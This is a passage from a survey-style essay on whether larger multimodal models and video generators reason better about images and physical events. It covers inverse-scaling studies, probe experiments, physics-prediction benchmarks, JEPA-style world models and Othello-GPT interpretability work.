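Zhao's team summarises this as about a third of questions staying wrong at every setting. That is slightly too strong, because an average below 20% allows for an occasional correct answer. Some of the questions may also have wrong answer keys, which scaling could not fix, but nearly a third is far too many for wrong keys alone to explain.

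A law with a floor near zero can fit models that never improve on many questions, because the floor is an extrapolation to unlimited size and detail. When the exponents are small, lingering errors can fall under a term in the formula that would vanish only at sizes nobody could build. A floor near zero therefore does not mean that the errors will disappear in practice.

The skill a question requires predicts the floor much better than the type of scene does. In a finer set of 33 floors, skill accounts for 37% of the variation and scene type for 8%. Questions about reading text or identifying objects mostly had floors near zero, but the floor for reasoning about aerial and satellite images was 78%.

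### When the larger model does worse

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling, where a larger model does worse than a smaller one from the same family. They gave 19 open models from four families the same 29,386 benchmark questions, grouped by the benchmarks' own categories, such as jigsaws and organic chemistry. For each category and each pair of models, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger one got right. They reported a case of inverse scaling if the difference was at least five and the category had at least 20 questions.

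By this definition, 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%) showed inverse scaling. The larger model was ahead in about 75% of comparisons. Many of the 375 cases could be due to chance, as only 133 are statistically significant at the 5% level. Those 133 are 1.3% of all comparisons, and two equally good models would show a significant difference up to 5% of the time by chance.

But chance is a poor explanation for the largest cases. On jigsaw questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model scored 84%, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62%. On the same questions, the smaller of two Molmo 2 models scored 79% and the larger scored 59%. Thirteen categories showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four families, and reasoning about several views of a scene showed it in all four.

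Most of these reversals are temporary drops in accuracy that otherwise rises with model size. When Saxena and colleagues compared the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes, the smaller one was ahead by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Some of the larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token. One Qwen model, for example, uses 3 billion of its 30 billion. When all such models are excluded, 193 reversals remain.

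In the main test, the models had to answer immediately. The team then repeated all 375 cases with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero, and only 96 cases still met the definition. Some of this drop would probably have occurred on any retest, because the team had selected cases where the smaller model did unusually well. The smaller model lost accuracy in 251 cases when it reasoned step by step, so the larger model's improvement does not fully explain the narrower gap.

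The remaining cases were mostly visual. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, 42% of the cases remained, compared with 8% on the main set of university-level MMMU questions. This fits the earlier evidence that longer reasoning helps little when a model misjudges what is in a picture.

BabyVision, the test built from children's puzzles, shows a similarly slow rise within one family. Chen and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL with reasoning on:

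| Parameters | BabyVision score |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14.6% |
| 8 billion | 13.1% |
| 32 billion | 17.4% |
| 235 billion | 22.2% |

The dip at 8 billion parameters is small enough to be chance. Over the whole range, a 59-fold increase in parameters added 7.6 points, or about 1.3 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching the adults' 94.1% would take more than fifty more doublings. This calculation shows roughly how little size alone contributed, though it extrapolates too far to be a serious forecast. The largest model is also a mixture of experts that uses only 22 billion of its parameters per token, so the 59-fold figure somewhat exaggerates the increase in size.

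### Whether the encoder or the language part is the bottleneck

If the vision encoder discards the details that matter, enlarging the language part can't bring them back. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MultihopSpatial* that the encoder is what limits models. They tested 37 models on 4,500 questions about photographs, such as which round cup on someone's right is furthest away. Each model had to pick an answer and give the coordinates of a box around the object. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, an answer counts only if the model's box and the correct one overlap by at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. On average, 59% of a model's correct choices had a box that failed this rule.

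Lee's team bases its argument on InternVL3.5, a family of models whose box score rose from 5.2% at 8 billion parameters to 27.4% at 38 billion. The larger model has an encoder with 6 billion parameters, while the smaller models have encoders with 300 million. Qwen3-VL models have small encoders at every size, and their scores barely rose as the models grew.

However, the same team's results undermine this explanation. The 38-billion-parameter model scored 27.4% with its reasoning mode on but only 9.7% with it off, slightly below the 4-billion-parameter model's 10.3%. The encoder is the same in both modes, so its size alone can't explain the jump. And the smallest Qwen3-VL model scored 31% without reasoning, using an encoder about a twentieth as large.

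*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the two parts of a model more directly. Models saw a square grid of coloured cells and a key such as "white = 0, red = 1", and had to write out the grid as numbers. GPT-5-mini copied 97% of 6 × 6 grids perfectly but no 9 × 9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash copied 97% of 9 × 9 grids perfectly but no 20 × 20 grids. On 12 × 12 grids with three colours, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters got 35% of cells right, about as many as it would by guessing.

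The team then trained a probe, a small network that reads the encoder's output directly. For the Qwen model and an InternVL model of the same size, the probe recovered every cell of a 32 × 32 grid. The encoders had kept the information, so the errors arose in the rest of the model.

Comparing sizes gives mixed results. Qwen3-VL's models with 8 and 32 billion parameters have the same type of encoder, and the larger one got 62% of cells right on 12 × 12 grids, compared with 35% for the smaller one. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the language part's size, which was large. InternVL's full model got worse on 12 × 12 grids, falling from 46% with 14 billion parameters to 40% with 38 billion, even though the larger model's encoder was twenty times larger and the probe's accuracy on the densest grids rose from 69% to 73%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that InternVL's language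 part could not use the encoder's richer output.

A third study also places the fault after the encoder. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) used pairs of overlapping point clouds, one red and one blue, that differ by a shift, a rotation or a change of scale. A typical question asked which way the red points should move to match the blue ones. Four open models scored between 47% and 52% on average, close to chance, while three commercial models scored 77% to 83% and people 84% to 94%. Probes recovered the right direction about 84% of the time from the encoders and 80% to 86% of the time from the last layer of the language part, so the information was still present late in the model but did not determine its answer.

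Gazak and colleagues compared model sizes only once, which is thin evidence about the effect of size. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters in Qwen2.5-VL raised the average score from 51.1% to 54.7%, but accuracy on questions about the direction of rotation stayed at chance. They ran the larger model in a compressed form that stores each weight less precisely, which may have lowered its score. It still did very well on the shifts that the smaller model could already handle, so compression hadn't impaired it generally.

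These results suggest that the errors come more from the language part than from the encoder, at least for simple images. The probe results need some caution because researchers train each probe on many examples of the exact task. A probe can therefore pick up information in a form the language part never learned to use. An encoder may also lose more information from tangled lines or a crowded street, which are harder to encode than coloured cells and dots.

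### What targeted training can fix

A modest amount of training might teach a model to use information it already has. Gazak's team found this with small open models, which reached about the same average accuracy as the commercial ones after training on 1,000 point-cloud examples. Training only the early and middle layers of the language part produced nearly all of the gain, and the encoder hardly changed. But models trained on ordinary x–y grids did not improve on circular ones.

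Lee's team also got a large effect, using photographs. It trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on 6,791 questions like those in its test, adjusting only the language part. Accuracy at choosing the answer rose from 37.8% to 62.9%, far above the 45.1% of the 235-billion-parameter reasoning version. The team achieved this gain without enlarging the encoder, which counts against its view that the encoder is the main limit. On five other tests of spatial reasoning, the trained model improved by 0.2 to 2.8 points. The training also helped a simulated robot that used the model, which completed 3.98 tasks in a row on average, up from 3.75.

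The BabyVision training experiment described earlier had the smallest effect, a gain of about five points, but this was enough to bring a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters level with the 32-billion-parameter version that lacked this training. In all three experiments, training on a few thousand examples or fewer raised the score at least as much as a fourfold increase in model size. The experiments also show that a company could raise its score on one visual test considerably without making its model much better at seeing.

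### From one generation to the next

Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test on which people scored 93.1%, gives the best record of progress in commercial models because Guo and colleagues tested several generations of them under similar conditions.

| Model | Score | Average reasoning tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5% | 2,416 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.5% | 2,888 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 1,496 |
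| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | 3,630 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31.2% | 3,298 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 2,298 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.6% | 2,456 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 31.9% | 3,166 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 39.8% | 1,858 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 10,407 |

Each score has a margin of error of three to four points. Allowing for that, Claude Opus improved with both releases and closed about 30% of the gap between Opus 4.8's score and the human score. OpenAI's Sol models and Google's Flash models each stayed about level for one release, then gained 15 and 8 points respectively in the next.

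The biggest jumps must come from changes in the models themselves, such as a better encoder, better data, more training or a larger network, rather than from longer reasoning. Opus 5.5 used about half as many reasoning tokens as Opus 5, and Guo's team ran it one effort setting lower. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash also used fewer tokens than the models they replaced.

A larger network seems the least likely of these to be the main cause. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash scored 30.9% and its Max version 33.0%, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 Flash and Pro scored 25.4% and 25.2%. The names suggest that Max and Pro are the bigger models, yet both differences are within the margin of error. Like the studies of open families, these pairs show that size adds little among models of the same generation.

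BabyVision scores have climbed even faster. The best score was 49.7% in January 2026, and developers reported scores of about 80% later that year. The later figures deserve less weight than Guo's because they are the developers' own and may come from different harnesses. The test is easier if a model can run code to measure shapes or trace lines than with the plain prompt Chen's team used. Chen's team also released the puzzles publicly, so developers could have trained on them or on close imitations.

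Humanity's Sixth Sense is less exposed to this problem because its questions were new in October 2026, after companies had released the models in the table. Its images and clips come from public websites, so some may have been in the training data, but without the questions and answers. Companies could still have trained on similar material, but that would probably help less than training on the test itself, judging by how little the gains in Lee's experiment carried over to other tests.

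### Why the comparisons disagree

The family studies use open models, mostly with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Saxena's team excluded commercial models because their makers don't disclose parameter counts. These studies would miss any visual skills that appear only in much larger models. Such skills may exist, but nothing in the measured trends suggests that they do.

A new generation of models also differs from the last in more than size. Companies add data, redesign the encoder, change how many visual tokens it produces and extend reinforcement learning. The experiments with targeted training show that one such change can have a large effect. Even models sold under one family name differ in some of these ways, so the family studies don't completely isolate size either. Less suitable training could make a larger model look like a case of inverse scaling.

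Increasing model size probably does little by itself to reduce visual errors, but the other changes companies make at the same time probably help a lot. This supports the sceptics' premise about narrow scaling, at least for the sizes researchers have tested. The premise looks weaker for broad scaling, because Opus nearly doubled its score over two releases without using more reasoning. But GPT-6 Astra, the best model on Humanity's Sixth Sense, still scores almost 40 points below people, and we can't tell from a few quick gains whether new training would remove the remaining errors or whether they are like the ones that persisted throughout Zhao's tests.

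Saxena and colleagues propose training models of several sizes with one fully published recipe, which would isolate the effect of size. Separating the other causes would take a larger version of this experiment. Researchers could build all twelve combinations of, say, three sizes of language part, two sizes of encoder, and training with or without puzzles that imitate the known tests. They would need to train some of the models more than once to see how much scores vary by chance, and test all of them on unpublished questions, including types of puzzle absent from the training data.

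If errors on the new puzzles fell as the language part grew, with the encoder and data held fixed, the sceptics would be wrong even about narrow scaling. If errors fell only with the larger encoder, companies would know to enlarge the encoder. If only the imitation puzzles helped, and only on similar questions, much of the recent progress on public tests might come from training for those tests.

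Twelve large models would be expensive, but a much cheaper check could test the last possibility. Someone could write several hundred new BabyVision puzzles of the original 22 types, keep them private, and give both sets to Gemini 3 Pro and to a newer model that scores 80%. If the newer model's lead were much smaller on the private puzzles, part of its gain would have come from preparing for the public ones.

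## Predicting physical events

The visual tests described so far mostly cover what a picture shows or implies. A world model must also predict what happens next, and researchers usually test this with multiple-choice questions. They give a model a state and an action, such as a robot arm about to push a cup, and ask which of several pictures shows the result. If the wrong pictures are absurd, the model can pick the right one without predicting the effect of the push. A good test therefore uses wrong pictures that differ from the right one in only one respect.

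### Wrong answers with one thing changed

Gao, Pi and colleagues built a large test called WM-ABench on this principle in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025). A simulator produces the wrong answers either by starting from the true state and carrying out a different action, such as pushing the cup left instead of right, or by carrying out the true action from a different starting state, with the cup somewhere else. Both methods give pictures that look very similar to the right answer, so a model has to predict what this action does to this state.

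WM-ABench has over 100,000 questions from six simulators and covers 23 abilities. Some questions test perception, such as which of two objects is larger or which path an object took. Others test prediction and involve one step, a chain of steps, or several causes at once, such as two balls hitting a third. To compare models with people, three online workers answered 50 questions from each task, and their majority answer counted as the human answer.

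Gao's team tested 15 models in all. The main results cover 11 of them, mostly from 2024. Qwen2-VL did best on average, with 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. On predictions with several parts, even the best models were far behind people:

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate through several steps | 43.8% | 90% |
| Predict a collision with several causes | 40.2% | 84% |
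| Predict the result of combined robot actions | 51.3% | 88% |

Almost every model scored near chance when asked which path a moving object had taken, although the same models were fairly good at telling whether it had moved. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model can detect movement from a few frames but has to combine all the frames to follow a path.

Success in one setting often did not carry over to another. Qwen2-VL correctly predicted the result of dropping an object 95.3% of the time in one simulator but only 59.2% in another. In the first simulator, it was close to chance on pushes. A general rule for falling objects should work in both simulators, so the model had probably learned something narrower.

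Simulated scenes look artificial, which might have put the models at a disadvantage. To check, the team adapted about 50 real examples for each of eight abilities. The models were nearly perfect at recognising colours and shapes, but scored only 23% to 40% on questions about paths, where guessing would score 25%. The artificial look is therefore unlikely to explain the weakness.

### Colour and speed

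Changing one thing at a time also shows whether a model mixes up unrelated properties. Gao and colleagues report that models tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones. A model that represented speed separately from colour would not make this mistake.

The team measures such confusion by how much accuracy varies when only the irrelevant property changes:

confusion = average of |p̄ − pᵢ| / p̄

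Here pᵢ is the accuracy for one colour and p̄ is the average over all colours. If a model counted red, green and blue objects correctly 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the confusion would be about 11%. In the real counting task, confusion from colour ranged from 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 17% for Qwen2.5-VL. Random variation also pushes this measure above zero, so the smaller values may not show a real effect of colour.

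### Whether poor perception explains poor prediction

A model that gets a ball's position wrong will mispredict where the ball goes, even if its physics is perfect. To separate perception errors from physics errors, Gao's team selected the cases in which every model had answered all the relevant perception questions correctly. If poor perception were the main cause of the errors, accuracy should have been much higher on these cases. Across four models, it changed by between −1.1 and +0.4 percentage points for collisions, by 1.2 to 4.0 points for sliding, and by 1.5 to 3.6 points for dropping.

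Gao and colleagues conclude that the models lack basic physical knowledge. That may be right, but the check only rules out large errors of perception. The team also found that models do well when two sizes or speeds are very different and badly when they are similar. A model can correctly identify the faster of two balls without estimating either speed accurately enough to predict where the balls will meet.

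### Newer models

Gao's team tested the four newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions per task. In a driving simulator, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted the result of a manoeuvre 81% to 85% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 98% for people. On collisions and sliding, scores rose from 47–60% to 60–79%. With 100 questions, the margin of error is roughly eight points, so the improvement in driving is too large to be chance. The newer models still scored no more than 70% at combining several views of a scene, while people scored above 90%.

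*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested much more recent models on real and AI-generated videos. For the prediction questions, the team showed the models only the beginning of a clip and took the correct answer from the rest. The wrong answers could be close to the right one, such as an object stopping just before a line instead of exactly on it. The team also asked what would happen if a condition changed, for example if a cobbled road replaced ice.

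| Model | Put shuffled frames in order | Predict the outcome | Predict after a changed condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.3% | 48.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 46.7% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 48.1% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 58.5% | 49.6% |

The newer models are far better at ordering frames, but OpenAI's models made no progress on predicting the outcome. A model that orders frames is shown the whole event and only needs to recognise a sensible sequence, while a model that predicts the outcome has to supply the missing part. Claude's prediction score rose by about 10 points, but with 135 questions each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

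The scores on changed conditions are less reliable, because there is no footage of what would have happened on the cobbled road. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those questions, and people checked them. Peng and colleagues give no human score on any task, so their results can't show how far the models are from human performance.

Humanity's Sixth Sense, by Guo and colleagues, compares models with people on similar questions. In its category for time and causes, which covers past events as well as future ones, people scored 97.0%, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 44.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. Many of the models' wrong predictions began with a misreading of the starting state. On questions about what comes next, 42% of their errors came from mistaking which way something was facing.

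### Predicting a moment in time

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *DynaPix*, found a more specific weakness. In their test, a model watches a clip of simulated objects moving, then picks the true later frame from four options. Most of the wrong frames come from other moments in the same scene. When the right frame was the one just after a collision, the best model that answers in words got 65.1%. When it was one or two seconds later, no model got more than 27.3%, with 25% expected from guessing.

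Three people showed the opposite pattern, scoring 58.3% on collisions and 83.3% on elapsed time. Together they answered only 59 different questions, so these figures are rough, but they show that people can answer the questions about elapsed time.

The collision score may also overstate how well models predict. The highest, 71.1%, came from VLM2Vec, a program that turns the clip, the question and each frame into lists of numbers and picks the frame that matches most closely, without ever working out a future state. A frame taken just after a collision may simply match the question better than the others.

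Nguyen's team then trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on written accounts of what happened in each simulated scene. Its score on collisions rose from 64.7% to 92.4%. Its score on elapsed time rose from 28.8% to 64.0% for one second ahead, but only from 26.6% to 37.6% for two seconds. Small errors in position may grow with every moment predicted, which could explain the smaller gain at two seconds, but the team did not test this.

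The study included two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, and both were near chance on every kind of question. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that scale alone does not help. Oddly, though, the two models scored 26% on collisions, while an 8-billion-parameter model from the same company got about 65%. Between 10% and 19% of the larger models' outputs contained no readable answer, which is too few to explain the difference but suggests that they had trouble with the format. The study left out commercial models.

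Models may do better when they can write the physics as a program. *PhySimCode* (2026) gives a model a video of a physical event and asks for code that reproduces it. On ten hard, hand-picked examples, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and two other recent models did far better than the ten older models in the main study. The sample is too small and selective to rank the new models, but the improvement is consistent with the earlier evidence that running code removes many of the errors in long calculations.

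### Why a realistic video need not obey physics

Video generators produce a future themselves, rather than recognising the right one among multiple-choice options. OpenAI presented its generator Sora as a step towards simulating the world, and Zidan and colleagues describe the debate that followed about whether such systems are genuine world models.

Training rewards a video generator for frames that resemble real footage, but most of each frame has nothing to do with how the event turns out. If a box sits near the edge of a table, the wood grain, lighting and background take up nearly all the pixels, while whether the box falls depends on a few millimetres of overhang. A generator can get everything else right and still show the wrong outcome. Both outcomes look natural, so a viewer who sees only one video has no reason to suspect an error.

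The Physics-IQ benchmark (Motamed et al., 2025) compares video models' continuations of filmed experiments with the real recordings. A score of 100 means that a generated video matches the recording as closely as a second recording of the same experiment does. The best model scored below 30. A model's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked.

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video generators from scratch on simulations of simple shapes that moved at constant speed, collided or flew in an arc, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models were nearly perfect on new examples within the range of that data. Training on more combinations of familiar objects also helped with new combinations. But the models failed when sizes or speeds lay outside the training range, and neither larger models nor more data of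 the same kind fixed this.

In those unfamiliar cases, the models seemed to copy the nearest training example. They matched colour first, then size, speed and shape. For instance, a model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a blue square. Kang's models were small and their world was very simple, so a company could reply that a generator trained on enough footage would rarely encounter anything unfamiliar. The experiment shows that such a generator could do well without having learned a general law.

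Google DeepMind researchers were more optimistic a year later. In *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners* (2025), they gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and an instruction for tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. It could outline objects, simulate the use of tools and draw routes through mazes. With ten attempts at each 5 × 5 maze, it solved 78%, compared with 14% for Veo 2. These results show a wide range of skills and quick progress between versions, but one success in ten attempts is useful only if something else can pick out the correct video, and a robot planning its next move has no known answer to check against.

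### Two scenes with opposite futures

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the idea of the table edge, in a stricter test of 11 video generators. The test has 300 pairs of nearly identical starting pictures in which one small difference reverses the outcome. For example, a box may rest slightly before or slightly past the point where it falls, or a ball may be just small enough or just too large for a gap. Half the pairs come from a simulator. To pass, a model must produce the right ending for both pictures in a pair.

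The best generator, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, got an average of 18.3% of pairs right, below the 25% expected from picking each ending by coin toss. It got 31.3% on the realistic scenes, but no model got more than 5.3% on the simulated ones. Scores this far below 25% suggest that the models usually produced an unclear ending or gave both pictures the same one, which is never right for both because the true endings are opposite. The scoring rule also lowers the results somewhat, since a video counted as wrong if the two AI judges disagreed about what it showed.

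Luo's team then tested whether the models responded to the decisive difference. They set up four states in equal steps, where only the middle step changed the outcome, for example by moving a box past the point of falling. A good predictor should change its answer only at that step. The generators changed theirs about equally often at every step. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a multimodal language model that answered in words from the same pictures, changed its answer at 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the others.

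Two further experiments show where the generators go wrong:

- When the prompt included the correct ending, the best generator's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. It could draw most of the right futures but had not worked out which one to draw.
- An AI agent that wrote code to measure the picture came close to finding the exact tipping point. Feeding its measurements into a physics engine changed only 4 of 761 predictions.

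The main difficulty in these scenes is measuring the state, because the physics is easy. Two differences between the tests may explain why Gao found instead that models predict badly even when they perceive correctly. First, Luo and colleagues deliberately chose events that depend on a simple threshold, so measuring the overhang nearly solves the problem, while multi-step navigation and collisions with several causes have no such shortcut. Second, Gao's perception questions were much coarser than the measurements Luo's test requires.

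The test has two weaknesses. Of the 300 realistic pictures, 241 are edited photographs or staged synthetic images, so their outcomes come from how the team built them, not from footage. Luo and colleagues also give no human score, and people would probably struggle with the closest pairs too. Neither weakness explains why a language model responds to the tipping point and the generators do not.

Larger generators, newer versions and training aimed at physics helped little. This counts against the hope that a network will form a world model by itself if it is trained on enough video, at least with present training methods. A language model did better on the same pictures, so they contained the necessary information, and generating pixels was apparently a poor way to extract it.

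### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun drew this conclusion about pixels years earlier. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture avoids drawing the future at all. An encoder turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, called features. A second network, the predictor, uses them to predict the features of a part that the training program has hidden. Roughly, training minimises

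error = |P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

where x is the visible part, y is the hidden part, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Since the error concerns features and not pixels, the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

This freedom means the encoder could give the same numbers for every video, in which case the predictor would always be right but the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the features of the hidden part come from E′, a separate copy of the encoder whose weights follow a slow average of the main encoder's weights. The training program does not directly adjust E′ to reduce the error.

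Meta released the best-known version, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025. Meta first trained the system on over a million hours of internet video, from which it learned how scenes usually develop but not what a robot's actions do. To add this, Meta trained a predictor that also takes an action as input, using less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The resulting system meets the definition of a world model because it has both a state and a rule for how actions change that state.

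To have the robot move an object, researchers give it a picture of the goal. The system predicts the features that would result from many possible sequences of actions and chooses the sequence that ends closest to the features of the goal picture. It carries out the first action, then plans again. Meta reported that robot arms in laboratories absent from the training data succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects.

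That is good evidence that a model can learn a usable rule mostly from watching. The tasks were short and simple, though, and longer ones needed a series of intermediate goal pictures. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position. This version could not take instructions in words, as a language model can, so it needed a picture of the goal.

### Scenes that respond to the user

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, also generates pixels, but it bases each frame on the user's actions as well as the earlier frames. It produces the scene one frame at a time, at 24 frames per second. No programmer writes the geometry or the physics. If a user paints a wall, walks away and comes back, the paint is usually still there, so the system keeps some record of parts of the scene that are out of view.

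DeepMind describes several limits of Genie 3. Scenes stay consistent for a few minutes, and the memory of particular changes goes back about one minute. Users and agents can perform only a small range of actions, and scenes with several independent agents are hard to simulate accurately. These limits matter less for a game than for training a robot, which might learn to rely on something that is true only in the simulation. Luo and colleagues did not test Genie 3, so we can't tell whether it would respond to a few millimetres of overhang better than the ordinary generators did.

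### Comparisons with language models

Learned world models have succeeded most clearly in games. DeepMind's MuZero became better than people at several difficult games without knowing the rules. As Zidan and colleagues explain, it learned to predict only the quantities it needed for planning. But each of these successes was in a narrow task with plenty of opportunity to practise.

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) invented a game, wrote its rules in ordinary language and turned these rules into an exact simulator. Agents trained in the simulator by reinforcement learning won about 79% of their games, while language models that had only the text won 11%. The language models made illegal moves and lost track of the position.

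The comparison favours the agents because they practised this one game and did not have to learn its rules, which were already in the simulator. A language model with access to a computer might have written a similar simulator itself. The experiment shows that tracking the exact state helps in a long game, which few people on either side of the debate would deny.

Combining the approaches may be more useful than choosing between them. *WorldMind* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets a multimodal language model request a simulated camera movement when a task depends on how a scene looks from another position. A video-based world model simulates the movement and returns its internal features rather than a picture. Across three tests of spatial reasoning, this raised scores by 16.0% on average over the language model alone, and by 8.3% over the best method that passes pictures between the two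 models.

An early experiment by the same team suggests why features added only a modest benefit. With little training data, a small Qwen model learned more from ordinary pictures, which it could already interpret. With more data, it did slightly better with the world model's features. On questions about relative direction, for example, it scored 67.2% with features and 65.2% with pictures.

None of these world models has yet beaten multimodal language models at a general task, such as answering varied questions about physical scenes or doing a range of office work. V-JEPA 2 can plan a robot arm's movements, which a chatbot can't do on its own, but that isn't a general task of this kind.

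All these systems also use deep learning and need scale. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot recordings because it had already learned from over a million hours of other video. WorldMind counts as broad scaling because it adds a component to a pretrained language model. If a system built entirely on LeCun's architecture overtook the language models, he would be right about their limits, but people who doubt deep learning as a whole would not be.

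## Searching trained networks for a model of the world

A network can answer correctly without keeping track of the world, as a look-up table for tic-tac-toe would, or keep track of the world and still answer wrongly. Tests of prediction measure only the answers, so researchers look inside the network to tell these cases apart. They have learned most from small networks trained on games, routes and orbits, because they know the exact state of the world in those settings.

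### Reading a fact and then changing it

As a transformer processes a sequence, each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token, often hundreds or thousands of them. These numbers are the network's internal activity. Researchers train a probe to read one fact from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

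Here a₁ to aₙ are the numbers at one layer, and w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights. Researchers fit the weights on examples where they know the fact, then check the probe on new examples. They do not change the network they are studying. A nonlinear probe is itself a small network and can detect more complicated patterns.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the network's activity, but the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the fact from simpler information there. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and measure how much less accurate it is.

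A harder problem is that the network may contain a fact without using it. The noise of a car's engine reveals its speed, but muffling the noise does not slow the car. To test whether the network uses the fact, researchers alter the network's activity so that the probe reads a different fact, let it finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes to match the new fact.

### Othello-GPT

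*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) took both steps with a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole position, and a disc can change colour many times during a game.

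The network was trained only on lists of moves, with an arbitrary token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. Nothing in its training data stated that there was a board, that C4 was next to C5, or that the discs had colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from training.

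A nonlinear probe identified what was on each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network.

For the intervention, the team picked a disc and adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output switched to the other colour. They had to do this at several layers, because later layers partly undid the change. Over 1,000 positions, the network's predicted moves then had an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, against 2.68 for its original predictions. The team also tried 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, against 2.59. These positions could not have appeared in training, so the network must have been working out the moves from its internal board.

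Linear probes did badly, misreading more than 20% of the squares, so Li's team concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the form was simple but the probes had looked for the wrong fact. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Let m be +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then

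colour = m × t

where +1 means black. A weighted sum can't calculate this product if the network stores m and t separately. When Nanda's team asked for "mine" and "yours" instead, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white.

Intervening also became much easier. The team could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity, which left an average of 0.10 errors, and could erase a disc by adding a different list, which left an average of 0.02. The discovery also shows that a failed probe may only mean that researchers guessed wrongly about how a network stores something.

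The internal board explains only part of what the network does. In the second half of a game, the network often identified the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough by then, because few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Altering the internal board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network seems to use both a model of the board and shortcuts.

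The Othello-GPT result extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways. But they trained the models on Othello moves, so the result does not show that a chatbot learns the board's layout from ordinary text.

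### Places and dates in ordinary language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for information about places and dates in models trained on ordinary text. They ran names through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recorded the activity at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or dates, from that activity. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Gurnee and Tegmark used places from the whole world, the United States and New York City, and concluded from a comparison with nonlinear probes that the models represent location linearly.

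*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) found that the smallest Llama-2 model arranges dates along a curve, so a straight line only partly describes how the model represents them. The paper reused earlier data on 29,503 songs, books and films from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States.

A network can contain a fact without using it. Writers mention Texan towns alongside other Texan towns, so a network that learns which names occur together has information that a probe can turn into rough coordinates. Finding those coordinates doesn't show that the model uses them when someone asks which of two towns is further north. A convincing test would shift a town's coordinates northwards inside the network and check whether its answers about neighbouring towns, directions and climate changed to match.

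Even if the model does use the coordinates, they are only a map on Andreas's scale, not an orrery or a simulator.

### Routes through Manhattan

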